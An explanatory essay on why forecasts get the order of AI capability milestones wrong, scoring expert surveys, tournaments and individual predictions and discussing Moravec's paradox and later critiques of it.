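# Why forecasts keep getting the order in which AI capabilities arrive wrong

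## What a forecast of order is and how it is scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually come as dates, and any list of dates also gives the order in which abilities will arrive. In 2016, for example, machine-learning researchers expected a robot to fold laundry before a computer could write a good high-school history essay. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked how long it would be until each task had an even chance of being possible, and their median answers were 5.5 years for the laundry and 7 for the essay. The essay came first, and language models now write such essays routinely. In December 2026, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for a robot.

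The order of this pair stayed the same when the question was asked differently. Some respondents instead gave the probability that each task would be possible within ten years, and laundry again came first, at 55% against 25% for the other task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined both sets of answers, and the gap widened, with laundry at 5.6 years and the other task at 9.6.

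Order matters because people prepare for things roughly in the order they expect them. Grace and colleagues began their paper with the driving jobs that automation might replace and the roads, laws and vehicle security that would have to change as a result. A labour ministry that expects machines to fold clothes before they can write will spend its retraining money on shop and laundry workers and be unprepared for trouble among copywriters. Similarly, a government that expects AI to help with computer break-ins before it helps anyone make a pathogen will hire network defenders first and biosecurity staff later. If the order is wrong, the money has gone to the wrong place, whereas if everything arrives five years late, the plans still hold and there is more time to carry them out.

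### How current systems are made

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software sets these numbers during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of text across a very large body of writing (and often images, sound and video as well). After each prediction, the software compares it with what came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Predicting text well takes some grasp of grammar, facts and how arguments work, so the model learns a good deal about each without anyone setting out to teach it.

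The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, a scorer rates the tries, and the software adjusts the model's numbers to make tries like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person who chooses between answers, a second model that imitates such choices, or a program that checks whether the answer is right.

Robot makers use part of this recipe. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026, reports that every leading company on the hardest household and factory tasks starts with a broadly pretrained model and adapts it with data from the task. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models each trained on a single task. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks.

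Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train or run a model. Training a leading model takes more than 10^25 operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems with known answers and one point for each problem solved. Developers compare models by running them on the same benchmark, and a high score is often the evidence for a claim that AI can now do something.

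### Timing error and order error

A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A milestone is a task and a standard, described precisely enough that people can date the first success. One milestone from 2016, for instance, was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

A forecast has a timing error if it is wrong about when a milestone arrives, and an order error if it is wrong about which of two milestones arrives first. A forecaster can make a lot of one kind of error and none of the other. The example below illustrates this with five invented tasks and two invented forecasters, Ines and Tom.

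| Task | Ines's forecast | Tom's forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a day's post | 2030 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Pick ripe strawberries | 2032 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Draft a simple will | 2034 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Cut hair | 2036 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Referee a football match | 2038 | 2030 | 2035 |

Ines's dates are off by three years on average and Tom's by five, so Ines's dates are more accurate. But Tom's order is perfect, because each milestone comes exactly five years later than he said. Ines put wills third when they came first, and refereeing last when it came third.

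Medical statisticians make a similar distinction when they test models that predict how long patients will survive. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* (Rahman, Ambler and colleagues, 2017) separates discrimination, how well a model distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones, from calibration, how closely its predictions match the real outcomes. A doctor needs discrimination to decide which patient to see first and calibration to tell a patient how long she has.

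### Feasible, demonstrated and in use

Every date in the table's last column depends on what counts as arrival. "Feasible" means somebody could build a machine that does the task, "demonstrated" means somebody has shown a machine doing it, and "in use" means people rely on a machine to do it for real work.

The order of two capabilities can depend on whether they are dated by first demonstration or by use. Suppose the table gives dates of first demonstration, which put drafting wills five years before picking strawberries. Suppose also that farms start buying strawberry-picking machines in 2037, but the law requires a solicitor to draft every will until 2045. Dated by use, wills come eight years after strawberries. Ines forecast strawberries before wills, so she is wrong about that pair if the dates are for demonstration and right if they are for use.

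The 2016 survey asked about feasibility, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the job within a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Nobody can observe feasibility directly. When Levermore (2023) scored the survey's short-range forecasts, he counted only what labs had publicly achieved. He pointed out that achieving a task shows it is feasible, but that a task may be feasible even if nobody has achieved it. Under this scoring, a task that no lab attempts looks late however easy it is, which can distort the order as well as the dates.

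Laundry shows how much room this leaves. In October 2022 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour. That was a speed record for a machine but still well short of a person, according to Popular Science's *Meet the world’s speediest laundry-folding robot*. In February 2023, Levermore marked both the laundry and the essay as not yet reached. The researchers' forecast that laundry would come first is therefore right if a demonstration of folding at any speed counts and the essay must meet the survey's full standard, but wrong if the robot must match the shop worker's speed.

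"In use" is no more precise. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* describes a system that a Bavarian laundry has used since November 2022 and that handles 500 to 600 textiles an hour, about as many as a human operator. It only loads the textiles into folding machines, but it could still meet a loosely worded milestone about laundry robots. Robots that do fold have since reached private homes, some with remote human help. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports that remote specialists step in when the machine cannot finish a fold. Another company, Sunday, put its robot Memo into 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) gives the company's own figures, according to which Memo handled 1,860 garments and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. Whether that counts as "unaided" depends on how the forecast defines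 the word.

Robots have had the most trouble meeting the speed requirement of the 2016 standard. A third company, XYZ, cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). Epoch AI put household robots in general at two to ten times slower than people. Even if one of the newest machines can match a shop worker's speed, it does so years after the essay.

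Epoch AI sorts tasks into five stages instead of giving each a single yes or no: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. In an uncut hour-long video, a humanoid robot sorted packages with over 95% reliability, at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. Epoch AI rated that task as validated in the lab because it knew of no real deployment. It rated picking mixed items in a warehouse, which robots already do for Amazon, as in production deployment.

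### Scoring an order

The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the tasks by forecast and again by arrival, take the difference between the two ranks of each task, and square it. With n tasks and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

In the order of the table, Ines's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the true ranks are 2, 4, 1, 5, 3. The differences, ignoring their signs, are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 14. Since n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/120, or 0.3. Tom's differences are all zero, so he scores 1. A forecaster with the order exactly backwards would have squares adding up to 40 and score −1, and randomly shuffled lists would score zero on average.

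A score on a short list of milestones is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Ines scored 0.3 on five tasks, but 41 of the 120 possible orders score at least that high, so a random order would do at least as well about one time in three.

Counting pairs is simpler. Five tasks make ten pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that the forecast puts in the right order. Ines got four wrong, putting post before wills, strawberries before both wills and refereeing, and haircuts before refereeing. Her score is therefore 60%, where tossing a coin would get 50% on average. Unlike the correlation, this share has a plain meaning, which is the chance that the forecast correctly orders two tasks picked at random from the list. Spearman's correlation also squares each task's distance from its correct place, so it falls steeply when one task is far out of place. Pair counting gives every pair in the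 wrong order the same weight, however far apart the two tasks are.

### Milestones that nobody has reached yet

Forecasters can rarely wait until every milestone on a list has arrived before scoring a forecast. Spearman's formula is then hard to apply, because two unreached milestones have no true ranks relative to each other. Comparing milestones in pairs still works. If one milestone in a pair has arrived and the other has not, their order is already settled, so only pairs in which neither has arrived have to wait. By Levermore's reckoning, the laundry and the essay were such a pair in February 2023. Once language models met the essay standard with laundry still outstanding, the pair could be scored, and it counted against the forecast.

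Suppose someone scores Ines's forecast at the end of 2033, when wills and post have arrived and the other three tasks have not. The order is then settled for seven of the ten pairs, which are wills with post and each of those two with each of the other three. Ines has five of the seven right, or 71%. By 2039 all five tasks have arrived, and her score has fallen to 60% because she gets only one of the last three pairs right.

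Early scores in general can be inflated in this way. Rahman and colleagues ran simulations based on two sets of patient records and found that the ordinary pair measure tended to rise as more outcomes remained unknown. They recommend a version that weights pairs according to how likely a case was to be cut off before its outcome was known. This helps when patients leave a study at different times, but milestones not yet reached all share one cut-off, the day of scoring, so their weights are equal and don't change the score. A pair score for a half-finished list is therefore best read as a score for the early part of the list.

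Many forecasts also include probabilities, which are commonly scored with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The score does not separate timing from order. If Tom had put 90% on each of the three tasks he expected by the end of 2030, he would have scored 0.81 on them, close to the worst possible, because none had arrived by then, even though he had their order exactly right.

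## How predicted orders compare with what happened

The survey that produced the laundry and essay forecasts covered 32 narrow tasks, and its organisers asked researchers the same questions again in 2022. The researchers ordered the tasks about equally well in 2016 and 2022, but not very well either time. The 2016 forecasts look decent overall, and much better than the 2022 ones, mostly because their timing was more accurate.

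### Two surveys of the same 32 tasks

None of the 352 researchers who took part in the 2016 survey ranked the list of tasks. AI Impacts explains that each person saw four tasks drawn at random and answered in either years or probabilities. Each task therefore got at most about 22 answers in each form, so the "predicted order" comes from comparing the medians of small and mostly different groups.

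The form of the question could reverse the predicted order of two tasks. Researchers' answers in years put the history essay three years before simple Python code, such as a sorting routine, but their answers in probabilities made the code twice as likely as the essay to be feasible within ten years. The code came first, so only the probabilities matched the actual order.

Levermore went through the list in February 2023, using the answers in years. He judged that labs had reached ten of the 32 milestones and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He scored the individual forecasts by giving each milestone a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, based on which of those levels the researchers expected its probability to have reached by then. The resulting Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying every forecast by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to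 0.29. The researchers were therefore about right on overall pace.

To test the order, he randomly reassigned the same forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31. If the researchers had known nothing about which tasks would come first, the shuffle should have made little difference on average, so he took the gap as slight evidence that they knew something about the order.

But he shuffled only once and got an unlucky draw. His method gives 24 milestones a probability of 10%, seven 50% and one 90%. The average score over every possible shuffle of those probabilities is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecast. Somebody who expected nine of the 32 milestones to arrive, but had no opinion about which, could have given each one a 28% probability and scored 0.22. The order in the 2016 answers carried some information, but much less than the gap between 0.21 and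 0.31 suggests.

Levermore noted that text generation and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Of the ten milestones he counted as reached, his method had given six a 10% chance, including writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Four of the eight milestones that the researchers gave at least a 50% chance had not been reached. Three of those involved video games and the fourth involved laundry.

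About 740 researchers answered the 2022 survey, and only 45 of them had also taken part in 2016. Alexander graded both rounds in his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that six milestones arrived earlier than the median 2016 forecast and six arrived later. He also found that nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 forecasts, and none arrived on time or late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

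Some of these forecasts were for milestones that had already been reached. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. Alexander wondered whether including an already-solved task had confused people, so he looked at five other milestones that no one had reached when the researchers answered. The researchers expected those five to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them all when it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander also calculated that the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method.

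### Why the two verdicts differ

Alexander's explanation is that people who have never thought hard about a task answer with a stock number of years. They give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for one that sounds medium, and about fifty for one that sounds hard, regardless of the year in which they are asked. In 2016 the medium-sounding tasks were about six years off, so the stock answer looked accurate. By 2022 those tasks were months away or already done, so the same answer was badly wrong.

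The two surveys allow a partial test. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates would have stayed the same if researchers held to a date, and moved six years later if they held to a fixed number of years away. The median shift was three years. Round numbers were common: 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years in 2016, and 16 had a median of exactly five years in 2022. Yet eight of the fifteen ten-year tasks moved only from 2026 to 2027, which looks more like holding to a date. The tasks whose forecasts moved most were generally ones people had thought nearly finished. The forecast for laundry moved by five and a half years and the one for Angry Birds by four. So the stock-distance account fits the tasks expected soonest well, but fits those in the middle of the list less well.

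It also describes wrong dates, but a forecast can get the dates wrong and the order right, as Tom's did. The important question is whether the tasks that sound easy arrive first.

Comparing milestones in pairs measures how well researchers predicted the order, separately from the dates. When Alexander graded the 2022 forecasts, nine of the milestones had arrived and 23 had not, so the order of 207 pairs was known. Excluding pairs that a survey tied, the 2016 researchers ordered 118 of 158 correctly (75%), and the 2022 researchers ordered 115 of 160 correctly (72%). By this measure, the 2022 researchers were almost as good at ordering as the 2016 researchers, even though their dates were much worse.

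Both figures somewhat overstate how well the researchers did, because three of the nine milestones had arrived before the 2022 survey began. Without those three, the 2016 order scores 69% and the 2022 order 61%, which is closer to the 50% expected from chance and more consistent with Alexander's low correlation. Even these numbers are based on very little evidence, because five of the remaining six milestones arrived with a single product, ChatGPT, and so are closer to one event than to five.

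The 2016 medians were also tied for 49 of the 207 pairs, nearly a quarter, so they gave no order for those pairs. For example, the median forecast was ten years both for machines writing code and for machines assembling Lego. The percentages don't show this weakness.

### Ten milestones, ten years on

Much more had happened by December 2026, especially in mathematics. The table lists ten of the 2016 milestones, the median forecast of years until AI would have an even chance of meeting each one, and the date when AI first met it.

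| Milestone | Forecast (years from 2016) | First met |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 5 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 10 | Not by June 2023 |
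| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 10 | Not by June 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 2026 |

The dates for the code and the essay come from Alexander, as do the six entries of "not by June 2023". Levermore judged the essay more strictly, but that doesn't affect the comparison, because no other milestone on the list arrived at about the same time.

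The date given for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, is based on results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, missing only the hardest problem, and that several systems got full marks in July 2026. Using the 2026 date for the Putnam would not change its place in the order.

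The theorem milestone is harder to date. Cotra decided in August 2026 that AI had met a similar milestone "in spirit", after AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs. In October OpenAI published over a hundred more solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians, including Tim Santens, who had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". A strict judge could still say AI hasn't met the 2016 milestone, because its wording also requires the system to come up with the theorems it proves, and people had posed these problems.

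Ten milestones make 45 pairs. Six of these pairs are tied in the 2016 forecasts, because code, Lego, the race and the song all have a median of ten years. If the six milestones unmet in June 2023 were still unmet in December 2026, on a strict reading of their wording, another 12 pairs have no settled order yet, which leaves 27 to score.

The researchers got eight of the 27 right, or 30%. They correctly put the essay before Lego, the race and the song, both the essay and the code before the two mathematics milestones, and the Putnam before the theorems. They got the rest backwards. They expected Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry to come before the essay and the code, and all six of the outstanding tasks to come decades before a machine did serious mathematics.

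Most of the researchers' errors came from the two mathematics milestones. In June 2023, when only the code and essay milestones had been met, the researchers had seven of the 14 settled pairs in the right order, exactly the average expected by chance. The mathematics milestones then settled 13 more pairs, and the researchers had 12 of those wrong.

Several of these dates are open to dispute, and the score depends on how a judge rules on them. The next table shows the score with one ruling changed at a time.

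| Ruling | Pairs right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Theorems not yet met | 8 of 21 | 38% |
| A robot won the 5 km race in early 2026 | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| AI wrote a good enough song in 2024 | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| AI won at Angry Birds in 2024 | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| StarCraft met in 2019 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Ten-year probabilities used as the forecast | 7 of 29 | 24% |

StarCraft makes the biggest difference, and there is a reasonable case for the earlier date. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players in 2019, but it read the state of the game through a software interface, and the survey asked for a program that played from a video of the screen. Without that condition, the score rises from 30% to 50%, because the researchers had put StarCraft near the front of the list and an early arrival puts it in the right order with almost everything else. The race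 and the song were in the middle of the list, so moving them corrects the order of some pairs and reverses others that were right.

None of these rulings raises the forecast's score above chance. But 30% is too low a score for the whole survey. This list of ten omits some of the researchers' successes, such as poker, which they correctly predicted would take three years, and it includes the two mathematics milestones they misjudged worst. The 75% for the full list in 2023 is too high, because it predates the mathematics results. Overall, the 2016 order did better than chance for about seven years, then lost much of that advantage when machines began to prove theorems.

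### Tournaments and panels since 2022

People who answer a survey have little reason to think hard about it, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known.

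The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results AI later achieved. Three of the results are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension questions about long texts).

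| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are mainly timing errors, since each question asked how far AI would have got by a fixed date. But the tournament's forecasters also put technologies in the wrong order, although nobody asked them for a ranking, because they expected AI to progress too slowly and climate technology too quickly. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

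Despite their general forecasting skill, superforecasters were only about as accurate as experts across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

The same institute now runs a monthly panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with answers from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the panel said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%.

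About a year later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). An early proof does not refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, but 60% spread evenly over the years is roughly four percentage points a year, so the typical panellist would have thought a proof in 2026 unlikely.

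LEAP is more useful for studying order when its questions are compared with each other. The median expert expected that in 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and assist with 18% of American working hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with results up to October 2026. The FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September. AI assisted with 5.7% of working hours at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4% that most people had expected for that date. AI therefore passed one of the panel's forecasts for 2030 years early while remaining far from another for the same year.

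Todd's other comparisons are similarly uneven, with test scores a year or more ahead of forecasts, revenue months ahead, and the wider economy roughly on schedule. He had forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now.

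Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he was also too slow, partly because he had expected a wide gap between AI solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. In 2025 he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a far wider gap. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of that kind was about 2054.

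Short-range forecasts can do better, because one field has less time to overtake another in a year. At the end of 2024, forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that it was 40.7%.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show that forecasts can still get the order wrong. According to Planned Obsolescence, in January she named two tasks in each of five kinds of work. She thought it about 80% likely that AI would be able to do the easier task by the end of the year, and about 20% likely that it would be able to do the harder one. In August she scored all ten predictions.

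| Kind of work | Task at 80% | August 2026 | Task at 20% | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Met | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not met |
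| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text game | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Met "in spirit" |

She judged mathematics well ahead of her predictions, game play and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. She also pointed out a bias in any such list. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and those tasks tend to be easier for AI too.

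The list did well as a forecast of order. If the party and the four-minute film count as unmet and the visual novel as met, pairing each 80% task with each 20% task gives fourteen pairs with a clear order, and twelve of them matched her prediction. Both errors involve the mathematics paper, which arrived before the film and the party.

The older forecasts made much the same mistake. Forecasters could tell which of two mathematical tasks was harder, and the easier one came first, but they had much more trouble comparing mathematics with other kinds of work. The 2016 researchers correctly predicted the Putnam before the theorems, and Todd correctly predicted FrontierMath before the Millennium problems. But in January 2026 Cotra, who follows AI for a living, still thought AI was four times as likely to organise a child's birthday party that year as to write a paper for a top mathematics journal.

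## Ranking tasks by how hard people find them

A forecaster comparing mathematics with party planning needs a common scale, and the obvious one is how hard people find each task. AI researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from that scale. Some of the field's founders thought that a machine able to do what clever people find difficult would have overcome the main obstacle. By the 1980s, roboticists had come to think that the tasks people find easiest would take machines the longest to master.

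### Chess before eyesight

In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs or qualitative statements (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). They had some grounds for confidence. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music with the counterpoint of Palestrina. But no computer beat a world chess champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

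All four predictions had the same deadline, so they don't rank chess against music. But researchers' view of chess did imply an order. Muehlhauser (2016), a history of AI forecasts, quotes an account of the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. On that view, chess would be harder than recognising a cup.

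MIT's plan for machine vision shows how simple researchers thought the task would be. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed that summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". In July their program would handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with patterned surfaces, such as cigarette packs, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a stored list. Programs that outline the objects in a photograph did not match people until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*), more than a decade after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

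Simon was roughly right about the order in which machines would become able to do human work, though badly wrong about the date. Muehlhauser quotes him writing in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, but that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, such as when operating earth-moving equipment.

### Moravec's reversal

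Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reversed the early expectation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec (1991) drew his evidence from laboratories that had connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that the reasoning programs of the time worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could still build only a complex and unreliable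 machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec explained the gap by evolution, in four steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have survived by seeing and moving well.
2. That competition organised large parts of the brain very efficiently for those two jobs.
3. Every person, and almost every animal, has the resulting skill, so nobody finds it remarkable.
4. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain does it poorly, and people mistake their own clumsiness for the difficulty of the task.

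A robot hand has to meet a higher standard than a chess program because people are superb at using their hands and bad at chess. Arithmetic is the extreme case of something people do badly. William Shanks took several years to work out 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and the digits after the 527th were wrong. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec suggested that clerical work tires people mainly because they have to suppress everything else the brain is doing, such as noticing the smell of the ink or a noise down the hall, which an adding machine doesn't have to do.

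Moravec also published a timetable, and its order was wrong. In 1991 he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, robots that learned from experience in the 2010s, and robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation in the 2020s. Robots that reasoned about the world roughly as people do would come last, in the 2030s, because he thought reasoning programs needed an organised picture of the world that only a robot could supply. *Ripples and Puddles* repeats the point and predicts that reasoning programs would continue to lack comprehensive verbal common sense. Language models learned much of this common sense from text while robots still had trouble handling towels. Moravec's paradox was about narrow reasoning such as chess. Someone who had extended it in 1991 to essays and research mathematics would have disagreed with Moravec and made a better forecast.

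### Erdil's version

Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience of the world. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, begins with a reason to doubt this, which is that the human genome is too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing each strength in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the genome at about 400 megabytes. Even at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, it would hold only 750 megabytes, less than 1/100,000 of the space needed.

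The genome can therefore specify only the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and how the brain learns. Each person's experience has to set the connections between neurons. On this account, evolution corresponds to designing an AI model and its training method, and growing up corresponds to training the model.

Erdil attributes differences in performance between people and AI to compute, data and algorithms. He estimates that leading AI systems already have at least as much compute as a brain and much more data, so he infers that people must have better algorithms for the tasks they still do better. Evolution would have produced these algorithms for skills that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if the others are bad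 at it, so there was little selection for it until human culture took off. Consistent with this, computers exchange information far faster than people can.

Erdil argues that the result seems paradoxical because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical person. Heavy selection leaves little variation in a skill, so the skill looks easy. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Moravec had noticed that people overlook skills everybody shares, and Erdil turned this into a forecasting rule: the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task.

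Equal training is hard to arrange. Professional footballers are far better than the median adult, but they have also practised far more, and nobody knows how wide the gap would be with equal practice. Another weakness is that long selection might not have kept improving these skills, because evolution might have reached the best possible design early on. Erdil infers that the skills did keep improving from the fact that AI still does badly at some of these tasks, but the theory is supposed to explain that same fact. He accepts that this argument is not decisive.

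He used the argument to divide work into two groups. AI would automate the first group sooner, at least in part. It included the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images) and large parts of senior management. The second group, which included car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, would take longer to automate because the work requires dexterity. Working in person would not protect teachers and pharmacists, who he thought needed little dexterity. He did not rank the tasks within either group.

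Two years later, the first two kinds of work are clearly ahead of the three trades. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and completes long software projects, while household robots are still slow at chores much simpler than plumbing. Art is probably ahead too, though not yet at the level of Cotra's festival film. There is little evidence about management.

Much of this order was already visible in December 2024, when language models could write code and robots could not fix a sink, so getting it right was not a severe test of Erdil's rule. Comparing two research skills is a harder test. Choosing what to investigate is as recent a skill as proving theorems, and people differ at least as much in how well they do it, so by Erdil's rule AI should have learned both at about the same time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers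 judge them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. Evolution does not explain that gap, which more likely exists because a program can check a proof.

### The tasks nobody mentions

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the paradox itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026. He points out that nobody has ever tested it by taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other. He argues that researchers see an inverse relationship between the two because they ignore tasks that are easy for both, which are too dull to discuss, and tasks that are hard for both, where there is no progress to report.

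The table below shows the effect with eight tasks, most of them from his essay.

| Task | For people | For computers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell how bright a picture is | Easy | Easy |
| Play noughts and crosses | Easy | Easy |
| Play football | Easy | Hard |
| Fold a towel | Easy | Hard |
| Search the whole web for a phrase | Hard | Easy |
| Multiply ten-digit numbers | Hard | Easy |
| Predict share prices | Hard | Hard |
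| Read an undeciphered ancient script | Hard | Hard |

The correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for computers depends on which tasks are chosen. Over the middle four rows it is −1, a perfect reversal. Over all eight rows, which include two tasks of each kind, it is zero. Adding ten more tasks like noughts and crosses to those eight would raise it to about 0.36. There is no agreed list of all tasks, so there is no true correlation.

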